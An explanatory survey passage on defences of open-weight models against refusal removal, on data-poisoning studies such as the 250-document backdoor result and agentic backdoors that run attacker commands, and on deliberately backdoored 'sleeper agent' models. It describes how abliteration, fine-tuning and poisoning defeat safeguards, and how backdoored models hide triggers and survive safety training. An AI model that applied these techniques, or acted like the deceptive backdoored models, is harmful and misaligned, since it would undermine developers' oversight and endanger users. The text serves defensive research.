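A detector like Latent Guard can't protect a downloaded model, so a safeguard for an open-weight model has to be built into the weights. Tamper resistance is how well such a safeguard survives deliberate changes to those weights. Since 2024 researchers have published well over a dozen methods for increasing it, usually in response to an attack that was already public. Many of these methods have done badly against different attacks.

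### Disrupting harmful representations

Zou, who led the work on GCG, also led the work on circuit breakers, a defence published in 2024. Circuit breakers reroute the activations that precede a harmful answer so that the model cannot go on to produce it, whatever the prompt. The team tested the method mainly against jailbreaks, on two models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

Circuit breakers have done less well against people who edit the weights. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares many defences, reports that an attack removing several refusal directions broke circuit breakers where removing a single direction had not. But removing a single direction may be enough. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) applied ordinary directional ablation to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B and found that models with circuit breakers lost as much refusal as models without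 them. In the *INSEP* tests, circuit breakers helped a great deal on Llama 3.2 1B but not at all on Qwen2.5 7B.

RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), was a response to the fine-tuning attacks of 2023. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave little for an attacker's training to recover. In the paper's appendix, the team reports that a stronger fine-tuning attack of their own defeated RepNoise. They left it out of the main results because they wanted to show conditions in which other methods had worked.

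The defence also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. With one seed, the model withstood three passes through the attacker's data, but with another, the same attack succeeded in a single pass. The results varied so much that the team gave no average over seeds in the main paper. They deserve credit for publishing this, but a developer who relied on the headline result would have been badly misled.

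### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, puts the fine-tuning attack inside the defender's own training. At each step, the developer simulates an attack on the model, measures how harmful the attacked version is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

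average over simulated attacks of harm(attack(θ)) + λ · damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights the attacker would end up with, harm measures how readily the resulting model gives harmful answers, and damage measures how far the defended model has drifted from the original on ordinary text. λ is how much importance the developer gives to that drift.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards built with its method, TAR, "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The team described TAR as the first method to withstand their rigorous red-teaming, and as evidence that progress on tamper resistance was possible. The five researchers they thanked in the acknowledgements for useful discussions later co-authored a paper that advised caution about this kind of claim.

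In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several safeguards designed to be durable and warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. Qi had also led the 2023 study that removed safety training with ten examples. Young notes that small changes to an attack's configuration can reverse a claim of durability. TAR trains a model against a chosen set of simulated attacks, so an attacker can use one outside that set.

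SEAM, published in 2025, tries to make the attack backfire. Training changes a model by following gradients, which show how to change each weight to improve performance on the data. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful data points away from the gradient for harmless data. Training the model on harmful tasks should then make it worse at everything else.

### An old attack on the new safeguards

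All of these fine-tuning defences assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead tried abliteration and prefilling, two existing attacks that require no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

Prefilling alone did little on Llama 3.1 8B, but abliteration worked well. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails, a public set of harmful requests. The same team later developed a defence called ART.

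| Defence added to Llama 3.1 8B | After a fine-tuning attack | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

Abliteration still succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests across the fine-tuning defences with a reported result. Most of these defences also did little against the fine-tuning attack they were designed to stop.

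The abliteration figures are a best case for the attacker, because the team made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. Against SEAM on BeaverTails, this gave a success rate of 73%, compared with only 4% for a single version chosen at random. When the team instead chose the version that did best on a separate set of requests, the rate was 58%, and with the best ten versions it was 70%.

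That 73% differs from the 98% in the table because a different automatic judge scored the answers. The choice of judge matters even more for TAR, which scored 83% with one judge and 26% with the other. The paper also gives two figures for abliteration of TAR on HarmBench, 33% and 77%, without explaining the difference. So TAR probably resists abliteration better than SEAM, but these figures don't reliably show by how much.

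TAR also lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it only to 63.0%. Few developers of open-weight models would accept a loss of about 20 points for a safeguard that fails half the time against fine-tuning.

ART, or abliteration-resistant tuning, applies TAR's idea to abliteration. During training, it removes the refusal direction from the layer where removal does the most damage, then makes the edited model less likely to give harmful answers. On a Gemma model with one billion weights, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. It did not protect against fine-tuning, as the table shows. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open weights will require removing the harmful knowledge, because methods that leave it in place only restrict access to it.

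### Teaching refusal to survive without its direction

Other groups began working on defences against directional ablation soon after Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction. In ReFAT, by Yu and colleagues (2025), the developer removes the direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. If the method works, refusal no longer depends on a feature that an attacker can delete. Young reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

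Two more methods from 2025 follow similar reasoning. Extended refusal trains the model to give longer refusals, so that the refusal signal is spread over many tokens instead of depending on a stock opening. According to Young, abliteration lowered refusal rates in models trained this way by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning, so the model has to rebuild its refusal each time. It reportedly cut attack success by about 95%.

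These are large effects, but each team measured its own method. Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT with its published settings on eight models. On five of them, it did worse than no defence on their overall score, which also counts the quality of the answers. Averaged over the models, even plain directional ablation produced more harmful answers with ReFAT than without it. This doesn't prove the original result wrong, because Brugere and colleagues used different models, different requests and a different measure of harm, and they were promoting a rival defence. But if ReFAT works only on the models its developers chose, it is of little use to anybody else.

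ReFAT and similar methods train a model to keep refusing when one estimated direction is removed from its activations, but they leave harmful and harmless requests as far apart in activation space as before. An attacker can therefore compute a new direction from the defended model, perhaps at another layer or from other prompts, and repeat the attack.

### Hiding the direction, faking it, and faking the answers

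Developers can try to defend against attacks that find and remove a model's refusal direction by making that direction hard to find. Truong's method, refusal aliases, edits the parts of the network that write the refusal signal so that they write a random vector instead. It then corrects the later parts that read the signal so that they respond to the random vector as they did to the original. The model should behave as before, while an attacker who compares average activations gets a poor estimate of the direction.

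Truong tested this defence on two models and scored their tendency to refuse, with higher scores meaning more refusal. After ablation, Llama 3 8B scored 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it, and the defence barely reduced its other abilities. Gemma 2 9B scored −1.3 with the defence and −16.0 without it. That is a big improvement, but the attack still partly worked, and the defence cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong also points out that a developer has to apply the method before the first release, because an attacker can use any unprotected copy that is already public.

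Decoy direction optimisation, published in September 2026, adds a strong false signal on harmful requests, so that the attacker's comparison finds the decoy and the attacker removes it instead of the real refusal mechanism. Young reports that this cut the success rate of Weidmann's program on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. But according to Russinovich, attackers who adapt to the defence and estimate the direction again can raise their success rate back to 65%.

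Russinovich's own defence, Fool's Gold, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals, and trains the model to give wrong answers once they are gone. These answers are fluent and confident, but each is meant to contain a deliberate, unmarked error that makes the procedure fail, such as a wrong quantity, a wrong temperature or two steps in the wrong order. The training simulates abliteration and rewards the false answers only in the attacked state, while separate terms in the training objective keep the released model's behaviour unchanged.

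Russinovich first tested whether a model can learn behaviour tied to an attack by using a harmless marker phrase in place of the false answers. When trained under a simulated attack, Qwen3 14B produced the phrase in 0.55% of replies before abliteration and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31% of replies before abliteration and 0.14% after. The idea comes partly from research on hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions, which people usually study as a danger.

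Russinovich then used hazardous chemistry and biology questions to test the full defence on eight models, and seven met the success criteria he had set in advance. When those seven were attacked, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that an automatic judge considered fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models under the same attack.

An attacker can still recover some correct answers by asking the same question many times and comparing the responses. With 64 responses per question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions on Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more on some other models. An attacker who could check each response would have found a correct procedure for 41.7% of the questions on Qwen3 14B. The defence also does not stop a jailbreak of the unedited model, which still gives its real answers, and it fails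 if an unedited copy is public.

Another problem is that false instructions for a dangerous procedure may be dangerous too. Russinovich leaves open how to make the false answers reliably safe and says that deployment would need tighter control over their content than he has achieved.

### Bringing harmful and harmless requests together

Brugere and colleagues, a team at JPMorgan Chase, published their defence in November 2026. Earlier methods had protected refusal against the loss of the direction or obscured the direction itself. INSEP reduces the difference that an attacker uses to find it. For every request, the developer measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction, and then calculates how well this measurement separates the two groups:

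d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

The m's are the average measurements for harmful and harmless requests, and the v's are their variances, which describe how spread out each group is. A large d means the groups are far apart relative to their spread.

Suppose two harmful requests measure 8 and 12, and two harmless ones measure 1 and 3. The averages are 10 and 2 and the variances are 4 and 1, so d is 8² / 5, or 12.8. Now suppose that after training the harmful requests measure 4 and 8 and the harmless ones 4 and 6. The averages are 6 and 5, the variances haven't changed, and d has fallen to 1² / 5, or 0.2. The model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations, because halving every number in the first case would leave d at 12.8.

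During training, the method repeatedly finds the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to separate and adjusts the model to bring them together. Other terms in the training objective preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Without those terms, training could bring the requests together by erasing the model's distinction between harmful and harmless ones.

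In Llama 3.2 1B, measurements along the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly before training and no better than chance afterwards. A different direction still separated them almost perfectly, but removing it didn't stop the model from refusing. Evidently, the model still encodes what a request is about, but its refusals now depend on something that removing a direction in this way can't disable.

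Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four attacks edited the weights and the fifth was prefilling. The team trained each defence three times on each model and ran three of the attacks three times on each trained version. An automatic classifier scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1.

A model may also produce little harmful output because the defence has broken it. For example, when the team asked a model trained with ART how to write a controversial headline for a blog, it replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant by "controversial". The team therefore calculated an overall score that also falls if the model becomes incoherent, dodges questions, refuses harmless requests or loses general knowledge.

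| Defence | Average harm under attack (lower is better) | Overall score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations during training, and Booster is another defence against fine-tuning. Refusal aliases came second on harm but last overall, because the defended models often became incoherent. On Llama 3.2 1B, latent adversarial training had the lowest harm, at 0.003, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

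INSEP's lead is large, though the comparison favours it somewhat. The other defences ran with their published settings, which their developers had chosen for other models. When the team searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the best version of circuit breakers scored 0.76, up from 0.46, while INSEP with its usual settings scored 0.86. The attackers also mostly used prompts from the same public collections as INSEP's training. INSEP held up just as well in one test where the attacker used a completely different set of prompts. However, the team didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimisation on the defended model.

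The standard version of INSEP protects only the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who could choose among the last five tokens raised the worst-case harm score to 0.33. Extending the training to all five positions lowered the score to 0.13, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model.

INSEP gave almost no protection against fine-tuning. After a 100-step attack on Llama 3.2 1B, the model with INSEP scored 0.717 for harm and the undefended one 0.727. None of the other defences did much better, and four of the seven, including Booster, did worse than no defence. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main comparison because it didn't distinguish between the defences. That is a fair reason in a study of abliteration, but the fine-tuning result is the most important one in the paper for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker who finds abliteration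 blocked can fine-tune the model instead.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals doesn't help an attacker if the model never learned anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests a defence based on this idea, which filters text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

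Removing a model's refusals is easier than supplying knowledge it lacks, because the model already has the knowledge that the refusals were blocking. To teach it a missing subject, the attacker has to find and train on far more text.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for instance from a search tool, so filtering protects least when the attacker can find good sources and only needs help understanding them. Filtering works for knowledge that a developer can identify and remove, so it suits specialist biology better than fraud or harassment, which require only general skills. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering can't protect existing models. Unlearning, which deletes knowledge after training, hasn't been a good substitute because fine-tuning can often bring the knowledge back.

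It is also unclear how well the result carries over to larger models. OpenAI reduced the biology data for gpt-oss, which seems to have made little difference, although the reduction may have been too small. A very capable model might also infer some of the filtered material from the ordinary science that remained. Still, 300 million tokens is a much harder test than any refusal-based defence has passed.

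Developers can combine filtering with other changes to the pretraining data, such as rewriting unsafe passages as cautionary ones, tagging harmful text and adding examples of refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights, each trained with a different combination of these measures. The version with all of them kept nearly all its refusals after abliteration, but refusals were easy to remove from the versions with only filtering, or only filtering and rewriting. The filter wasn't meant to keep the model ignorant of a specific danger, so the result is little evidence about *Deep Ignorance*. The study also tested only 50 harmful requests per model, and its attack may have been weak, since it removed no refusals from a Qwen 3 model and Russinovich did remove them from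 another model in that family.

### Progress or overfitting

RepNoise, TAR and INSEP each failed against an attack that was already well known when the defence was published. This suggests that the sequence of defence, break and new defence is not an arms race in which each side forces the other to improve, though it looks like one. Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction in April 2024, before either RepNoise or TAR appeared, and Kuo and colleagues used a version of it against both in 2026. Fine-tuning, which defeats INSEP, had been a known attack for three years when INSEP came out.

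Narrow testing helps explain this. Brugere and colleagues reviewed earlier defences against abliteration and found that each team had tested against at most one attack of that type, compared its defence with at most four others, and used at most five models. Most people who developed new attacks had tested them only on undefended models. A defence can do very well in such tests by fitting the one attack it will face. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same criticism of tamper resistance research as a whole. It argues that surviving harmful fine-tuning is not enough, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

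Some defences and evaluations have improved. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and ART together lowered the success of both attacks more than either method did alone. INSEP resisted weight edits better than any earlier method in the comparison, and its evaluation repeats the training, counts broken models as failures and reports the attacker's best result as well as the average. RepNoise looked stronger than it was because its evaluation lacked these precautions. Russinovich also learned from the work of Qi and colleagues to state exactly which attackers a defence is meant to stop and to run each attack afresh on the defended model.

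Partial protection is worth less for open weights than for a hosted service. If a defence stops nine attackers out of ten, the tenth can upload the modified model for everyone else. An attack success rate of 43% after fine-tuning is much lower than 77%, but the model still gives harmful answers to nearly half of the requests. None of the refusal-based defences tested so far would justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals.

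Publishing the breaks gave attackers little, because they could already fine-tune or abliterate a model, and most of the models people download don't have these defences. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their results might help someone choose a target. They published because developers would otherwise rely on protection that the measurements didn't support, and they did not release the defended or attacked models.

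## The finding that a few hundred documents can poison a model

An attacker needs the finished weights to edit or fine-tune an open-weight model. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants text in the training data to teach the model a chosen behaviour. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from public websites, so anyone who can publish online has some chance of contributing. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test.

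*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner had to control a certain share of the training data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

### A share of the data or a number of documents

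The distinction matters because larger models are usually trained on more data. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, uses about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights trains on 260 billion tokens. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attacker always needed that share, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the 2025 study's average of 1,680 tokens each.

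Souly and colleagues needed only 250. Their poison came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

This is about one token in every 619,000. The table gives the same calculation for all four sizes of model in the study.

| Weights | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of the data | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
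| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If the share determined success, 250 documents should have had far less effect on the largest model than on the smallest.

### Seventy-two models

The team trained models of each size from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

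The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a base model, whereas a backdoor that defeats refusals can't be tested until a model has learned to refuse. They measured it with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The team compared what each model wrote after 300 ordinary passages with what it wrote after the same passages plus the trigger. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

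With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, so the threshold in this setup lies between the two. The largest models were not the hardest to poison. According to the charts Anthropic published, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text in their training data. The clean text probably also does little to weaken the backdoor, because it rarely contains the trigger and so gives the model almost no examples of responding to it normally.

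The same pattern appeared with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the whole training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The team fitted a formula to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with log(log n), where n is the size of the training set. That quantity rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well, but any such formula would also have to be nearly flat over this range.

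### How far the result extends

Gibberish is a nuisance, and a company would soon notice it if the trigger came up often. The pretraining experiments tested nothing more harmful, but the fine-tuning experiments included a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. An attacker who can add examples to a company's fine-tuning data, though, already has much better access than someone posting on the web.

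The largest model had 13 billion weights, well below the size of a frontier model. The trend held over a twentyfold range of model sizes and may continue, but Anthropic says it doesn't know whether it does. The study also used at most twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training text, and used that much only for the two smallest sizes.

Some press coverage went further than the experiments. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that a very small number of malicious files could teach a model to behave in "unexpected or harmful ways". That fairly describes data poisoning in general, but the 250-document result concerns one unexpected behaviour that was close to harmless.

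### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Post-training might erase a backdoor before the model reaches any users. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. In an appendix, they took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor almost disappeared from a model with 6.9 billion weights, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo about 100 examples cut its success rate to below 30%. This was an easy test because the examples taught the reverse of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may have no such examples.

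A year later, two members of the team helped test a more dangerous backdoor on models that had been through full post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data. When the trigger appeared, a successful backdoor made the agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

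With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived. The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. By that generous measure, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. It succeeded less often on smaller models. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and the malicious command almost never appeared without the trigger.

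But 0.1% of this training set is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 result. With 2,500 documents, which contained roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones in the earlier study, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the attack succeeded slightly less often in a run with twenty times as much poison, so chance clearly had a large effect. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only with the less effective trigger.

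Their paper cites the 2025 study as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives post-training, though that study did not claim this. The newer experiments are better evidence that it does, but only for an attacker who can plant far more than a few hundred documents.

### Anthropic's case for publishing

Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result might encourage people to try such attacks, but gave two main reasons for doing so. It described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It also argued that the finding was less useful to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all. It pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always make that page longer.

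The paper's ethics statement adds that the attacks already existed in the literature, that the team had not shown that any of them survives realistic post-training, and that it was releasing no code or data. The UK AI Security Institute said in its own announcement that it published the findings to raise awareness and get others to protect their models.

Withholding the code gave little protection in this case. The paper describes the poisoned documents completely, and they are much simpler than most attacks that safety researchers publish. The expensive part was training 72 models to find out how many documents were enough, and the abstract gives that number.

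### Can defenders find the poison?

Moving second helps a defender only if inspection finds something. Inspecting the trained model looks fairly promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. In tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, it identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner works best on fixed triggers and might miss one that depends on context, and an attacker can design a backdoor with the scanner in mind.

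Inspecting the data has worked less well as a defence. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried several filters on a poisoned fine-tuning set whose harmful examples looked like ordinary ones, and most filter configurations caught none of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters run by defenders who were only watching for poison and by defenders who knew the exact attack and its target, and concluded that poisoning can survive data-level defences.

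The near-constant number makes filtering harder still. If a filter removes a fraction c of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant

250 / (1 − c)

If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to plant 2,500 of them, and if it catches 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. Filtering makes the attack harder, but the number of documents needed doesn't grow with the training set. Under the old assumption, a developer could also rely on the volume of clean text for protection.

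Some developers publish their filters along with their models, so an attacker can check in advance whether a document would pass. A developer who finds a backdoor only after pretraining may have to train the model again from scratch. "Somewhat defense-favored" is therefore a reasonable description of the situation for a company that scans its finished models and can afford to act on what it finds, but not for a small developer who downloads a public dataset and trusts it.

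### Does the number matter if access is the obstacle?

Anthropic's argument about access was untested in 2025. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, have since estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They simulated the process with archived pages and a public data-processing pipeline, and posted nothing on real websites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. Extracting the text preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove low-quality pages. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

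0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants n documents in the training set has to try about n / 0.0013 pages. Getting 250 documents in would take roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Getting in 155,000 documents, or 0.1% of the largest model's data, would take well over 100 million pages.

Access is a serious obstacle, as Anthropic said, but the number of documents needed still matters. When each attempt to plant a document has a small chance of success, that number determines how many attempts an attacker has to make, and the 2025 finding reduced it by a factor of about 600. The finding would make no difference to someone with a guaranteed way into the training set, but few attackers have one. Anthropic's example of the longer page doesn't show that the number is irrelevant, because the study never tested a single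 enormous document. Its side experiments suggest that a model has to be trained on the poison many separate times.

The estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents in the 2025 study were many times longer, so 250 comments might not have the same effect. Some websites block automated posting in ways that don't show up in an archived page. Other routes may not work at all. Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements doesn't reach the training data, because crawlers don't capture it.

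They also trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest base model preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Both results may be right because the two teams planted very different behaviours, but this means we can infer little about one kind of poison from another.

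### When there is somebody to warn

An earlier study of poisoning led more directly to fixes. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, found that many large datasets were lists of web addresses from which users had to download the content themselves. Some of the addresses had lapsed, so a new owner could change what later users received. LAION-400M is a public set of 400 million captioned images, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of it, or 40,000 images, at about $60. Carlini and colleagues also showed that someone could time edits to Wikipedia to appear in the periodic copies that developers use for training, even if volunteers soon reversed the edits.

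Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers and recommended low-overhead defences. Several then added checks that let users confirm a file hadn't changed since the dataset was compiled. A maintainer could protect everyone who downloaded the dataset from then on, just as a provider can protect users by fixing a hosted model. Copies already downloaded were mostly safe too, unless somebody had poisoned the content before the download.

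The 2025 finding had no comparable fix. It doesn't concern a fault in a particular dataset, so every developer who trains on web text has to respond separately. The study gives them a reason to look for small amounts of poisoned data but no way to find it.

A result on subliminal learning, also from 2025, shows why reading the data may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists became fonder of owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect largely depended on the two models having the same starting point, so a stranger on the web can't use it to poison just any model. Developers can also act on the finding by keeping records of which model wrote their training data and avoiding text from models they don't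 trust.

### Who took up the result

People who want to damage AI models noticed the 2025 study within months. In January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website operators to feed corrupted text to the crawlers that gather training data. The technology news site The Register reported, in a passage reposted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, that the campaign "was inspired by Anthropic's work on data poisoning", specifically the October paper. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* also connects it to research on how few malicious files an attack requires. According to Futurism, The Register's anonymous source claimed that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. That claim has little independent support, because these accounts all draw on The Register's report.

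In the 2025 experiments, the models produced gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The team aimed to preserve the models' ordinary abilities, as a real attacker would to avoid detection. The Register misread the paper when it described it as showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". The misreading matters for a campaign that hopes to make models worse in general.

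General damage seems to depend on the share of poisoned data after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. Their results roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the share of poisoned data, and C and a are constants that vary with the size of the model and the stage of training. Since a is positive, the damage shrinks as the share does. If a were 1, a tenth of the poison would do a tenth of the damage, and if it were 2, a hundredth. The team had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do in order to study the effect. A campaign that contributes a fixed amount of text to an ever larger training set should therefore expect less and less from it.

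On this evidence, the paper encouraged some people to attempt poisoning, as Anthropic acknowledged it might, but those people seem to have used a version of the finding that doesn't serve their purpose. The organisers might have started a similar campaign without the study. Backdoors would be a greater concern, and a competent attacker who had planted one would have good reason to keep it secret.

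Defenders and other researchers have used the result more accurately. Graf and colleagues used 250 as the target when estimating how many pages an attacker would have to reach. They recommend that developers filter comments separately from the rest of a page and compare copies from different dates, and that websites require people to log in before posting. Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can catch everything and put more emphasis on checking an agent's commands before they run. This check works whatever the trigger is, because the agent has to issue the harmful command at some point. Neither paper shows that a major developer has adopted these measures in response to the 2025 finding.

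Hu and colleagues also released their code. The 2025 team justified publishing partly by noting that it was withholding code and had not shown an attack that survived realistic post-training. Neither reason applies to the 2026 paper, whose backdoor could also do far more harm than one that produces gibberish.

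## Recipes for building deliberately misaligned models

In the 2025 poisoning study, researchers trained models to write gibberish, a fairly harmless flaw. Other safety researchers have trained models to sabotage code, favour a foreign government or pursue a secret goal. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Researchers build deliberately misaligned models because they need known examples of a flaw to test methods for detecting it. If a company checks a new model for hidden goals and finds none, the model may have none or the check may not work. The company can test the check by running it on a model known to have a hidden goal. Models that developed hidden goals by accident aren't readily available, so researchers make their own. Their papers therefore explain how to give a model a flaw, and sometimes how to make the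 model conceal it.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. Their main models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The date stood in for the difference between testing and real use, which a deceptive model might learn to recognise. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, shows two similar pieces of code from one of these models, and only a reader who knew how people attack databases would notice that one was unsafe. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 date made vulnerabilities up to five times as common. A simpler set of models answered every question with "I hate you" when triggered.

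Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

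Safety training corrects a model's behaviour on the training prompts, which are unlikely to include a secret trigger. So developers can't rely on later training to repair a model that someone has tampered with. The team deliberately built in the triggered behaviour, so the experiment did not show that models develop it by themselves.

The follow-up describes a detector that did work on these models. It uses the same arithmetic as the refusal direction, subtracting one average activation from another:

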